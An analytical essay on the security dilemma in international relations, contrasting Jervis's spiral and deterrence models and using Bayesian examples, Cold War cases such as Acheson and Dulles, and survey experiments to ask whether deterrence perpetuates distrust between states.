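A security dilemma can arise even between states that understand each other. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a "spiral as tragedy", in which each state knows that its defences threaten the other and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Two such states may fear each other without distrusting each other. Distrust begins only when a state treats its rival's weapons as evidence of the rival's motives.

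Van Evera also describes two kinds of spiral that result from blunders. In one, a government wrongly believes that threats make other states compliant, so it responds to each failure with a bigger threat. In the other, which is especially important for distrust, a government does not realise that it is threatening something its rival cares about, so it mistakes the rival's response for unprovoked hostility.

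### Forgetting that one's own weapons frighten others

At US Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear it. Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

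A state that arms to defend itself knows that it means no harm, and may assume that its rival knows this too. It then sees no honest reason for the rival to object to its weapons, so if the rival objects or arms in response, it concludes that the rival must be planning something. The weak point is the assumption that the rival knows the state's intentions. People who assume this can take almost any reaction to their own policy as proof of the rival's guilt.

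Acheson reasoned similarly the following year, when American troops in Korea were advancing towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), he thought the Chinese knew that the United States was no threat to them and so would not intervene to defend themselves. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only as unremitting hostility. The Indian government had understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, Indians considered the attack unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. It seems to be much easier to understand a country's fear of others than its fear of one's own country.

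The same assumption makes an arms buildup look less risky than it is. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, explained Jackson's view that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the arms, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the buildup would make a peaceful Soviet government more afraid and suspicious of the United States.

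Governments can learn to take seriously the possibility that an adversary fears them, as the United States did while it and the Soviet Union were deterring each other. Jervis reported in 1978 that most American decision-makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear American aggression, and that 36 per cent of military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

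### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two opposing accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, frightened states provoke each other with threats. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it doubts that its opponents will fight.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | To be safe | To expand |
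| What the rival thinks of the defender | It may be planning an attack | It wants to keep what it has, but may not fight for it |
| If the defender arms | The rival grows more afraid and arms too | The rival holds back |
| If the defender concedes | The rival grows less afraid | The rival demands more and ignores later warnings |
| Usual example | Britain and Germany before 1914 | Germany under Hitler in the 1930s |

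The second model's name, the deterrence model, is misleading, because a government can practise deterrence without believing the model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that deterrence theory in general assumes little about how expansionist the rival is or how it will interpret a concession. The deterrence model adds the assumptions that the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and knows the defender is not greedy. It also assumes that backing down over one issue damages the defender's credibility on others.

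Historians can argue about how well the usual examples fit. British officials before 1914 were already having the argument Jervis later described. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office called for firmness and warned against conciliation in a memorandum on German intentions. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the office, wrote a rebuttal, and many liberals also thought Germany's motives were largely defensive. Jervis wrote in 1988 that it was still uncertain whether the view guiding British policy was correct. He suspected that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known it would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together.

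That would not necessarily refute the spiral model. Glaser observes that German leaders could have wanted war and provoked it deliberately because they felt insecure. To discredit the model, a historian would have to show that insecurity did not drive them. This is a fair point, but it makes the model very hard to test, since aggressors commonly say they are afraid and some believe it.

The deterrence model fits Hitler better, at least in its predictions about concessions. The British government hoped that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, but he wanted much more, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. But the model also implies that a firm enough threat would have kept the peace. Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, thinks that deterring Hitler was probably impossible unless Germans had overthrown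 him. Jervis thinks that confronting Germany earlier would have let the Allies fight on better terms but would not have prevented war.

A rise in tension does not show which model is right. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats during the 1930s, and in 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, even though the exchange looks like a spiral. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight rather than accept it, so each side correctly saw the other as an obstacle to its aims.

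### When each remedy goes wrong

A government that believes the spiral model will offer concessions and limit its arms, while one that believes the deterrence model will build up its forces and refuse to yield. Either policy can do great harm if the government has misjudged its rival.

When a government threatens a frightened rival, the rival may adopt wider aims or become more willing to use force, according to a course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. The government then assumes that its first threats were too mild and makes stronger ones. Two states with only minor differences can reach the brink of war in this way, each having collected a good deal of evidence that the other is hostile.

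Now suppose the rival is an aggressor and the government makes concessions. The rival concludes that its threats worked, so it makes new demands and backs them with new threats. If the government finally decides to stand firm, the rival may not believe it and may push far enough to start a war. British views about the causes of the First World War misled policymakers in this way in the 1930s. Jervis argues that these views inclined them to treat Hitler as insecure. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the existing order, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it.

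The risk in conceding also depends on why the rival thinks it got what it wanted. According to the handout, concessions to a state that knows it is an aggressor are especially likely to look like weakness. They are safer if the rival believes, even wrongly, that its claim is just, because it can then attribute the concession to the merits of its case. A strong rival is more likely than a weak one to think its threats won the concession. Giving up territory or resources that make the rival stronger is dangerous whatever the rival thinks the reason was, because it may then be able to take things it could not take before.

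Because intentions are so hard to judge, Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if the judgement is wrong. Such policies would combine a credible willingness to fight with a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. Some Americans thought the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for nuclear disarmament, did this. They reasoned that the plan offered the Soviets adequate guarantees if they were sincerely afraid, and that rejecting it would reveal that they wanted expansion more than security. Jervis writes that this assessment does not hold up in retrospect. A Soviet government that feared the United States might well have doubted American guarantees and rejected the plan for that reason, so a rejection would not have been clear evidence that it wanted expansion more than security.

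### How much a rival's weapons should change one's mind

The Baruch Plan's supporters were trying to learn about a rival's motives from its behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when this works. Let *h* be the observer's belief that a rival is hostile, *a* the probability that a hostile state would arm, and *b* the probability that a benign state would. After seeing the rival arm, the observer should believe that it is hostile with probability

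*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer puts the probability that its rival is hostile at 0.5, and thinks that hostile states arm with probability 0.9 and benign ones with probability 0.6. If the rival arms, the observer's estimate rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. It is reasonable for the observer to become somewhat more suspicious, because hostile states arm more often in this example.

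If the observer thinks that benign states are just as likely to arm as hostile ones, the belief becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), which is 0.50 again. The observer has learned nothing from the weapons, so distrust neither increases nor diminishes. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) makes the same point in a note, against the common idea that uncertain states should assume the worst. Without new information, a state's assessment of its rival should not change.

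An observer like Acheson does not see why a benign state would need weapons. Suppose this observer starts out thinking the rival is equally likely to be hostile or benign, and that hostile states arm with probability 0.9 but benign states with probability only 0.2. Seeing the rival arm raises the observer's belief that it is hostile from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the rival arms again and the observer reasons in the same way, that belief rises to 0.95.

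| Observer's estimate of how often benign states arm | Belief that the rival is hostile after one build-up | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

All three observers saw the same weapons and agreed about how hostile states behave. They differed only about how likely a benign state is to arm, and an observer's estimate of that can depend on how frightening it thinks it is. Suppose a benign state arms with probability 0.9 if it is afraid of the observer and 0.2 if it is not. An estimate of 0.6 is then correct for an observer that thinks four in seven benign rivals are afraid of it. The estimate should be 0.9 if the observer is sure that all benign rivals are afraid of it, and 0.2 if it is sure that none are. What a state learns from its rival's weapons therefore depends on how threatening it believes it looks to others.

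If suspicion rises when a rival arms, it must fall when a rival holds back. In the case where benign states arm with probability 0.6, suspicion should rise from 0.50 to 0.60 if a rival arms and fall to 0.20 if it does not. Arming therefore does a benign state more harm than the rise to 0.60 suggests, because the state could have lowered suspicion to 0.20 by not arming. The observer's average belief across all the rivals it might face would still be 0.50, since three-quarters of them would arm and a quarter would not.

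That balance does not hold if the observer does not account for its own threats. Suppose benign states arm with probability 0.6, but the observer assumes 0.2. Its estimate of the probability that a rival is hostile will rise to 0.82 if the rival arms and fall to 0.11 if it does not, averaging about 0.64 across all rivals. The observer will come to think the world is more hostile than it first supposed, although its original estimate was correct.

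### Rational states that spiral

Scholars had often explained such growing suspicion by psychological bias, but *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that suspicion can grow without it. In the model, each of two states is either greedy or seeks only security, and neither knows which the other is. Each also receives private, unreliable intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. Because this intelligence is private, neither knows how much the other fears it. In the first round the states decide whether to build arms. In the second they decide only whether to attack, because the game then ends and new arms would be useless.

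The spiral occurs when fearful security seekers build arms, as greedy states do, while trusting ones hold back. A state that sees its rival build learns only that the rival is not a trusting security seeker. If half of all states are greedy, a quarter are fearful security seekers and a quarter are trusting ones, the probability that a rival is greedy rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, when it builds. Two fearful security seekers will both build, and each will have good reason to trust the other less, though neither has made a mistake. But a rival that holds back must be a security seeker, so suspicion can also disappear in the same situation.

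An observer will read a rival's defensive build-up as aggression only if it thinks the rival might feel safe. If it were certain that any security seeker would be afraid and would build, it would learn nothing from a build-up. Earlier accounts considered the extreme case, in which a biased observer is sure that its rival has nothing to fear. In a note on Kydd's result, Glaser points out that merely thinking the rival might feel safe is enough to start a spiral between security seekers.

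Kydd also investigated when security seekers can show their intentions by not building weapons. He found that weak states, and states that would suffer heavily from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to do so. Those that would suffer most have more to gain by calming a rival, and a weak state may give up little by going without weapons that would not have won a war anyway. Statements of peaceful intent are less useful because greedy states can make them too. The kaiser told a British newspaper that Germany was building its navy against Japan, a claim Kydd calls preposterous, and the interview worsened relations with Britain. Kydd later developed his work on restraint into a fuller theory of reassurance.

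A modest rise in suspicion can change what a state does. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) presents a simple model in which a normal state gets 1 from mutual restraint, 0 from mutual conflict, *g* < 1 from acting aggressively against a rival that holds back, and −*l* < 0 from holding back against an aggressive one. If the state expects all normal rivals to hold back, it should hold back too if the chance of facing a bad one is below (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*). With *g* at 0.4 and *l* at 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. A state that puts the chance at 0.50 would hold back, but it would stop doing so if it reasonably raised its estimate to 0.60, as in the earlier example.

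Researchers disagree about how often real conflicts begin this way. Kydd concluded that tragic spirals between states seeking only security probably account for a small share of observed conflicts, particularly as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true when states deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, a state may misperceive its rival's conduct without the rival knowing it. The rival then cannot tell why the state responded as it did, and a single misperception may begin a long or even permanent conflict. Such conflicts can remain quite likely even when misperceptions are very rare.

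Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* also models the deterrence side of the argument. In the model, arms races arise when two states have a real conflict of interest and are uncertain whether one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. The model supports the hawks' complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed. These states may learn about each other's endurance by competing, but a misunderstanding about motives is not why they arm.

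### Greed, insecurity and the kind of forces

Kydd's greedy states can also be insecure, a possibility central to Glaser's 1992 revision of Jervis's models. Glaser classifies a rival by how insecure it is and by whether it is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. Neither covers a rival that is both greedy and insecure.

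A rival that has expansionist aims and also fears for its own security is particularly hard to handle, because a weak defence may tempt it, while a stronger one may frighten it and so make it harder to deter. In a 2024 essay, Glaser suggests that Russia may be an example. In his interpretation, Russia had designs on Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting the country, and the prospect of NATO expansion then made Russia insecure as well. Giving up expansion might have delayed the invasion without preventing it. Glaser thinks that holding out the possibility of membership while leaving Ukraine outside the alliance may have been the worst policy, because it could frighten Russia without sufficiently deterring it. This interpretation of Russian motives is disputed, but it shows why evidence that a rival is afraid does not prove that it is benign.

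Glaser also argues that the effects of a military policy depend on the forces a defender chooses. The more useful those forces are for attack, the more they tend to increase a rival's insecurity. The choice also affects what the rival can infer about the defender's motives. Jervis had argued that if defensive forces differ clearly from offensive ones, states content with the existing order can recognise each other. A country that relies on fixed fortifications and a small army poses little threat to its neighbours. If it could defend itself that way but builds a large mobile force instead, they have some reason to question its motives.

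In January 1939, Neville Chamberlain correctly inferred that Germany was arming for more than defence. When Mussolini told him that Hitler's arms were defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked of further armaments, "what then did she want them for?" Similarly, according to Glaser, China perceived the Obama administration's decision to move more American forces to East Asia as hostile because it thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes. This inference depends on an accurate estimate of what the other side needs for defence, and Jervis warns that states tend to underestimate those needs because they underestimate how threatening they themselves are.

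Glaser distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its security from those it could do without. Forces it does not need are more likely to suggest bad intentions, though a government may have bought them as bargaining chips or for domestic political reasons. A rival that is good at analysing military requirements can tell the difference more easily, but one whose officials exaggerate threats to protect their budgets may not. The defender cannot entirely solve that problem by designing its forces carefully.

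Defensive forces can alarm a rival too. Jervis quotes a German foreign minister who said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. Glaser argues that China would see even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan as threatening, because they would make the island harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence. The dispute is about who should control Taiwan, so better-designed weapons cannot resolve it.

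Finally, Glaser suggests that a threat can shift the balance of power between a rival's domestic factions. An official who has always distrusted the defender might win an argument or get a job because of a new deployment. The state's policy would then become more distrustful even though no one in the government had changed their mind.

### When deterrence raises distrust and when it does not

A deterrent raises distrust when the rival thinks a hostile state would be more likely than a benign one to deploy it. This inference can be sound, as when a state buys offensive forces it does not need. But the rival may also draw it by mistake because it has forgotten how much it frightens the state deterring it. Either way, the policy has produced distrust and not merely preserved it, so the self-perpetuation claim is true in its stronger form.

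Deterrence leaves distrust unchanged when hostile and benign states would deploy the same forces and the rival has little else to judge by. If a benign state could safely have held back, and a hostile one would not have, then the benign state's weapons preserve suspicion that restraint might have reduced. In that case deterrence also perpetuates distrust, though in a milder way. But restraint may not have been safe, because a state facing a rival like Hitler might have reassured its enemy and been conquered.

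In other cases deterrence makes little difference. Even unexpected weapons have a small effect between friends. If Britain thought there was a 1 per cent chance that France was hostile, and gave a French build-up as much weight as the forgetful observer did, its estimate would rise only to about 4 per cent. Rivals may also learn about each other's intentions from something other than weapons. Suppose a state keeps its missiles, which give no evidence of its intentions, but withdraws its troops from a disputed territory. If benign states would do this with probability 0.6 and hostile ones with probability 0.2, suspicion should fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

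The claim that deterrence prevents the relationship from changing requires much more than a security dilemma. Distrust would be permanent only if a hostile rival were just as likely as a benign one to take any action open to the benign one, or if the observer assigned its rival's hostility a probability of exactly 1, which no evidence could lower. Some officials may come close to that certainty, but the logic of deterrence does not require it.

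Supporters of deterrence have often neglected to explain how a hostile relationship could end. In his 1989 article, Jervis notes this gap in the argument for keeping the peace through superior strength and mentions one exception. The diplomat George Kennan had suggested, without much conviction, that containing the Soviet Union might eventually lead to changes inside the country that would make better relations possible. Jervis wrote that people had often disparaged this idea, but that it now seemed to be right.

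## Why distrust survives good behaviour and quiet years

Distrust often outlasts years of good behaviour, even though Bayes' rule implies that a government should become less suspicious of a rival that does things hostile states seldom do. People who distrust a rival tend to find a bad motive for whatever it does, and their distrust can discourage it from behaving well. Deterrence also makes peace harder to interpret, because a government that deters a rival with threats cannot tell whether the rival would have attacked without them.

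### Friendly acts taken for tricks

Trudy Govier, quoted by D'Cruz, writes that when we distrust someone, "even evidence of positive behavior and intentions is likely to be received with suspicion". We suspect that the person is trying to mislead us, and we end up counting the good behaviour against them. The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that trust and distrust both lead people to experience events in ways that reinforce the attitude they already have. A person who trusts and a person who distrusts may therefore see the same act and both become surer of what they already thought.

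Distrust can persist even after the belief behind it has changed. Karen Jones, another philosopher D'Cruz discusses, points out that we can believe someone is trustworthy and still be too anxious to rely on them. Similarly, a government might accept a more favourable assessment of its rival while its armed forces plan and buy weapons as before.

Trying harder to look honest may not reduce distrust. D'Cruz imagines a shopper who zips up every bag before entering a store and keeps both hands in view. Con artists also work hard at seeming trustworthy, so the effort itself can look suspicious. Governments that campaign for peace can look suspicious for the same reason.

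Some resistance to new evidence is reasonable. Jervis argued in 1968 that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing theories and images, but also that nobody can do without theories. If a government has good grounds for thinking its rival hostile, one friendly speech should barely change its mind. It makes a mistake only if it would count either a friendly or an unfriendly speech as evidence of hostility. If it believes that hostile states are especially likely to make friendly gestures as a trick, it should be reassured when a rival makes none.

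### Dulles and Soviet restraint

The best-known example of someone who reasoned this way is John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Joseph Stalin died a few weeks after Dulles took office, and the new Soviet leaders began a "peace offensive" of conciliatory statements and proposals. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, examined how Dulles's beliefs affected his view of the Soviet Union. Holsti quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who called the national image "the last great stronghold of unsophistication", and started from the idea that officials act on their image of another country, whether or not it is accurate.

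Dulles presumed that the Soviet Union was implacably hostile, and explained away contrary evidence as propaganda or weakness. Political psychologists call this way of thinking the inherent bad faith model. Weakness is an especially convenient explanation, because anyone who accepts it can treat a rival's restraint as a reason for more pressure.

In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1,200,000 men within a year. TIME's *Foreign News* reported that British officials thought this might be as much as a third of the total, and described the Western response as confused and contradictory. Dulles told reporters that he would rather have Soviet soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

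Dulles may have been right to read little about Soviet intentions into the cut, since a country with nuclear weapons can manage with fewer soldiers and a hostile government might have made the same cut to save money. But it is hard to imagine him reading as little into an increase of 1,200,000 men.

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a related habit in Dulles's public statements about the peace offensive, Soviet disarmament proposals and American brinkmanship. He tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. Someone who reasons this way will think that firmness has worked if the rival becomes milder and that the country needs more firmness if the rival becomes harsher, so nothing the rival does can count as a reason to relax.

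However, a Secretary of State speaks in public to reassure allies and persuade Congress, so Dulles's public statements may not show what he believed. In one discussion with colleagues, he said that Soviet intentions were doubtless still bad but that "their behavior, at least, was better". He thought the Soviets might eventually become more civilised, and questioned whether the United States should want to prevent the improvement. He had evidently noticed the change but did not take it as evidence of better intentions.

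*American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56* (Ullrich, 2014) describes a mental "dam" that kept Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower from revising their view of the Soviet Union until 1956. The United States relied heavily on nuclear threats throughout those years. The delay supports the claim that distrust resists evidence, but the eventual shift counts against the claim that distrust cannot ease while deterrence lasts. Later in 1956, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, which gave Americans a new and better reason for suspicion.

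### Losing the reason and the occasion to behave well

Distrust can also bring about the behaviour that the distrusting party expects. D'Cruz argues that people who are distrusted without good reason lose an incentive to behave well if they feel that nothing they do will prove them trustworthy. They also lose the chance to prove it, even to themselves, because nobody relies on them.

Psychologists have seen something similar in experiments. In 1974 Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper reported that white interviewers sat further away from black job applicants than from white ones and made less eye contact. When trained interviewers then treated white applicants in the same cold way, those applicants performed worse. An employer watching either set of interviews might have blamed the applicants.

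A rival's distrust can remove a benign state's reason for restraint even if the state does not resent it. Suppose that restraint would reduce the state's security by 3 units, and that convincing its rival of its good intentions would add 10. Restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of convincing the rival is above 30 per cent. The state will hold back if it puts that chance at 50 per cent, but it will arm if it thinks the rival's distrust has reduced the chance to 10 per cent. The rival will then see the behaviour it expected from a hostile state, so its distrust will have made benign states harder to tell from hostile ones.

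Deterrence mainly removes the chance to attack without suffering devastating retaliation, so a deterred state cannot easily show that it would have kept the peace anyway. Similarly, a shopkeeper who locks everything in cabinets will have few thefts but will not find out which customers are honest.

Some philosophers recommend breaking the circle by trusting first. H. J. N. Horsburgh, developing an idea of Gandhi's, called this "therapeutic trust", which means relying on people partly to make them more trustworthy. D'Cruz asks what right we have to be brave on behalf of others who would suffer more than we would if the trust were misplaced. That objection is stronger for governments, which would be risking their citizens' lives. Pamela Hieronymi adds that such trust may inspire people who think the doubts about them are reasonable, but may strike others as high-handed. A government that believes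 it has done nothing wrong might well resent an offer that a rival presents as a test of its good behaviour.

### From people to states

The arguments about incentives and occasions apply fairly directly to states, because they require only that governments weigh the consequences of their actions and learn from what they see. The claim that distrust damages a distrusted person's self-esteem is much harder to apply to states, because a government has no self-esteem apart from the feelings of its members and citizens.

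Biased interpretation is an intermediate case, because only people interpret evidence, but states usually do it through committees, which might correct their members' errors. But in a large experiment by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and co-authors, groups began with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their estimates less when they received new information. Resolve is different from hostility, since a benign state may be determined to defend itself. But if groups are also slow to revise their views of a rival's motives, committees will make distrust last longer.

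A leader can make the problem worse without ordering anyone to lie, because subordinates who know what the leader expects may report whatever fits. The leader then sees the expectation confirmed by people who appear independent. An individual with no staff doesn't face this problem. But states can replace the people who interpret the evidence, as when an election brings in officials who never shared their predecessors' suspicions.

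*The Damocles Delusion* argues that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. It reports experiments in which people who thought their country's power was rising perceived more threat than those who thought it was falling. An analysis of the language American officials used in declassified Cold War documents found that a sense of American power went with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This does not prove that feeling powerful caused the sense of threat, since both might rise during a crisis. But if the argument is right, a government that builds up its deterrent to feel safe may become more suspicious of its rival.

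### What ten quiet years can teach

Even an unbiased observer learns little about a rival's intentions from peace under deterrence, because the rival may be peaceful or the threat may have worked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is hostile. It thinks a hostile rival would attack in 1 per cent of years if it faced a deterrent and in 20 per cent if it did not, and that a benign rival would never attack.

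With a deterrent in place, the probability that a hostile rival goes ten years without attacking is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. A benign rival is certain to do so. After ten quiet years, the government should put the probability that its rival is hostile at

(0.80 × 0.904) / (0.80 × 0.904 + 0.20) ≈ 0.78.

Without a deterrent, a hostile rival would have only about a 0.107 probability of going ten years without attacking. After ten years of peace, the government would therefore put the probability that its rival is hostile at 0.30, far below its starting estimate. With a deterrent in place, the same ten years barely change that estimate.

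| Quiet years | Belief that the rival is hostile, with a deterrent | Belief that the rival is hostile, without one | Chance that peace lasts this long without a deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 0.20 |

A government that kept its deterrent would need about 222 quiet years to become as confident as the undefended government was after ten. If it thought its deterrent would always stop even a hostile rival from attacking, it would learn nothing about the rival's intentions from any number of quiet years.

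Officials who worry that their deterrent is weak should therefore take more comfort from a quiet decade. If they think a hostile rival would attack in 5 per cent of years despite the deterrent, ten quiet years should lower their belief that the rival is hostile from 0.80 to 0.71. A government contradicts itself if it says its deterrent has been too weak to rely on but gives it nearly all the credit for ten years of peace, though it might say the weakness is new.

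The example is simpler than real rivalries. A benign state might attack out of fear, and a threat could make that more likely. Governments also change, so forty peaceful years may be weak evidence about a leader who took power last month.

In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, Weiner suggests luck as another explanation for the absence of nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the report on as a real attack. Weiner thinks another officer probably would have. If the two countries escaped war by luck on such occasions, their escape does not show that deterrence worked. It also shows little about either government's intentions, because neither had decided to attack.

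Weiner also complains that supporters of deterrence explain away its failures. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Some people think this threat worked, because NATO countries sent no troops, but Weiner calls it a failure, because they sent increasingly sophisticated weapons. Whether it worked depends partly on what Putin was trying to prevent. If people decide that only afterwards, almost any outcome short of war can count as a success.

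### Learning without lowering one's guard

Giving up a deterrent would be a reckless way to learn about a rival. In the example, a government that gives it up has about a 71 per cent chance of being attacked within ten years, compared with about 8 per cent if it keeps it. Weakening the deterrent would also be risky. If a hostile rival's yearly chance of attacking rose to 5 per cent, the government would have about a 32 per cent chance of being attacked within the decade, and ten years without an attack would lower its belief that the rival is hostile only to 0.71.

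Distrust does not fall on average when a government drops its guard. The belief drops to 0.30 if peace lasts, but that happens only 29 per cent of the time. Otherwise the rival attacks and the belief rises to 1. The average is still 0.80, the same as with a deterrent, although the government's belief becomes more accurate.

The claim that deterrence perpetuates distrust is therefore strongest when the rival is benign, because deterrence then preserves a mistaken distrust that experience would have corrected. If the rival is hostile, deterrence preserves a correct distrust while preventing the attack that would have confirmed it. The government does not know which kind of rival it faces, so it may be reasonable to keep a deterrent that does the relationship some harm.

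But a government can also learn about a rival from whether it accepts intrusive inspections of its forces. Suppose that a benign state would accept them with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.1. If the rival accepts, the government's belief that the rival is hostile should fall from 0.80 to 0.44. It would take about 160 quiet years under deterrence to lower that belief as much, and the government can keep all its weapons while it learns this from inspections.

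Dissent inside the rival country can also help outsiders judge its intentions. If journalists, scientists and legislators there argue openly about military policy, outsiders can find out who wants war, who opposes it and who is winning the argument. A government that silences these people hides this evidence from its rivals, including any that might have reassured them. Public debate can still mislead, because leaders may stage some of it or ignore it.

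A state's conduct towards countries that no one has promised to defend is also evidence of its intentions. The Soviet Union had little reason to fear that NATO would fight for Hungary in 1956, so its decision to invade revealed more about its intentions than the fact that it did not invade West Germany, which NATO had promised to defend. For the same reason, restraint towards a weak and unprotected neighbour should count in a state's favour.

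### Whether threats provoke

The argument so far has been that deterrence hides evidence about the rival. A threat might also make its target more determined to resist, which researchers call provocation. Provocation is hard to study using historical cases. Americans became far more willing to fight Japan after Pearl Harbor, for example, but the attack also taught them about Japan's ambitions and came when they were already growing more concerned about the war.

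Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tried to separate these explanations with survey experiments. They gave an online sample of US citizens different versions of a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea, then asked how the United States should respond. The *p*-values below are the probabilities of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the event had no effect.

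| What happened in the scenario | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the US military | No attack | Willingness to use force rose from 40% to 64%, and people preferred more escalation (*p* < 0.001) |
| Planes flying dangerously close collided, killing the US pilot | A near miss | People preferred more escalation (*p* = 0.002) and tolerated higher economic costs (*p* = 0.044) |
| A US pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol | No death | No increase on any of four measures of resolve |

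A pilot's death made people more determined when it happened in a confrontation, but not when a storm caused it. If people simply did not want a death to be in vain, the death in the storm should have had the same effect. Dafoe and colleagues think concern for honour, revenge and reputation explains the difference. The attack and the collision both made people care more about punishing China and honouring the pilot, although avoiding a wider conflict remained their main concern overall.

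The collision result helps separate provocation from distrust. People who read about the collision had much the same beliefs about China's military intentions as people who read about the near miss, yet they wanted a tougher response. The attack did change people's beliefs about China, but an attack is good evidence of hostility.

These results also concern violence more than standing threats. Dafoe and colleagues found in their review of history that deaths are central to provocation, and missiles that stay in their silos for forty years kill nobody. The experiments are therefore better evidence about crises, or patrols that might lead to collisions, than about general deterrence.

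Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman propose a different mechanism that does not require a death. They draw on the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people try to reassert their freedom to choose when they feel someone is taking it away. A state might then resist a demand because it comes with a threat, even if it would lose little by giving way. This seems more likely with compellence than with deterrence. A state that never wanted to attack loses no freedom it cares about when a rival forbids it to attack, though its leaders may still dislike being told not to.

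Leaders can restrict their own options by invoking a foreign threat. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China, and found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. In principle, it made little difference whether the provocation was recent, remembered or exaggerated. A government that has spent years denouncing a rival's missiles may therefore find it harder to respond when the rival becomes conciliatory.

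According to HKU's *Faculty members*, an experiment in China during the trade war with the United States found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting the outcome as a win, which may make a dispute easier to end. But the United States could undermine this effort by also claiming a win, even if it was the one that had backed down. When two governments both need to claim victory, each can easily frustrate the other's attempts to end a dispute.

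Provocation can also make a threat more convincing. Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, model a challenger whose threats increase its target's resolve. A bluffer has good reason not to make its opponent more determined, so a state that takes this risk is less likely to be bluffing. If so, the threats that deter most reliably may also be the ones that most harden the other side.

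### Whether it helps to see the rival's point of view

Imagining themselves in the rival's place may not help officials who, like Acheson, forget how frightening their own country looks. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek examined this remedy in a 2024 article, using parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking among the public in both countries, but taking the other side's perspective was a less dependable remedy than many scholars had supposed. Its effect varied with what people already believed, and it could make them more hostile.

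Imagining an adversary's position gives people no new information about what its leaders want, so they fill the gap with the beliefs they already had. An American who thinks Chinese leaders are frightened may see why they want more missiles, while one who thinks they are planning a conquest will imagine the planning more vividly.

Abbe (2026), who reviews behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that recommending empathy and perspective-taking as a remedy for misperception carries risks. Americans and Chinese may typically interpret a situation differently, so an American who asks "what would I do in their place?" can confidently reach an answer that no Chinese official would recognise. Researchers can seldom check such answers, because even historians with access to the archives often disagree about what a government intended.

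## Why a threat needs a promise, and which forms of deterrence leave room for change

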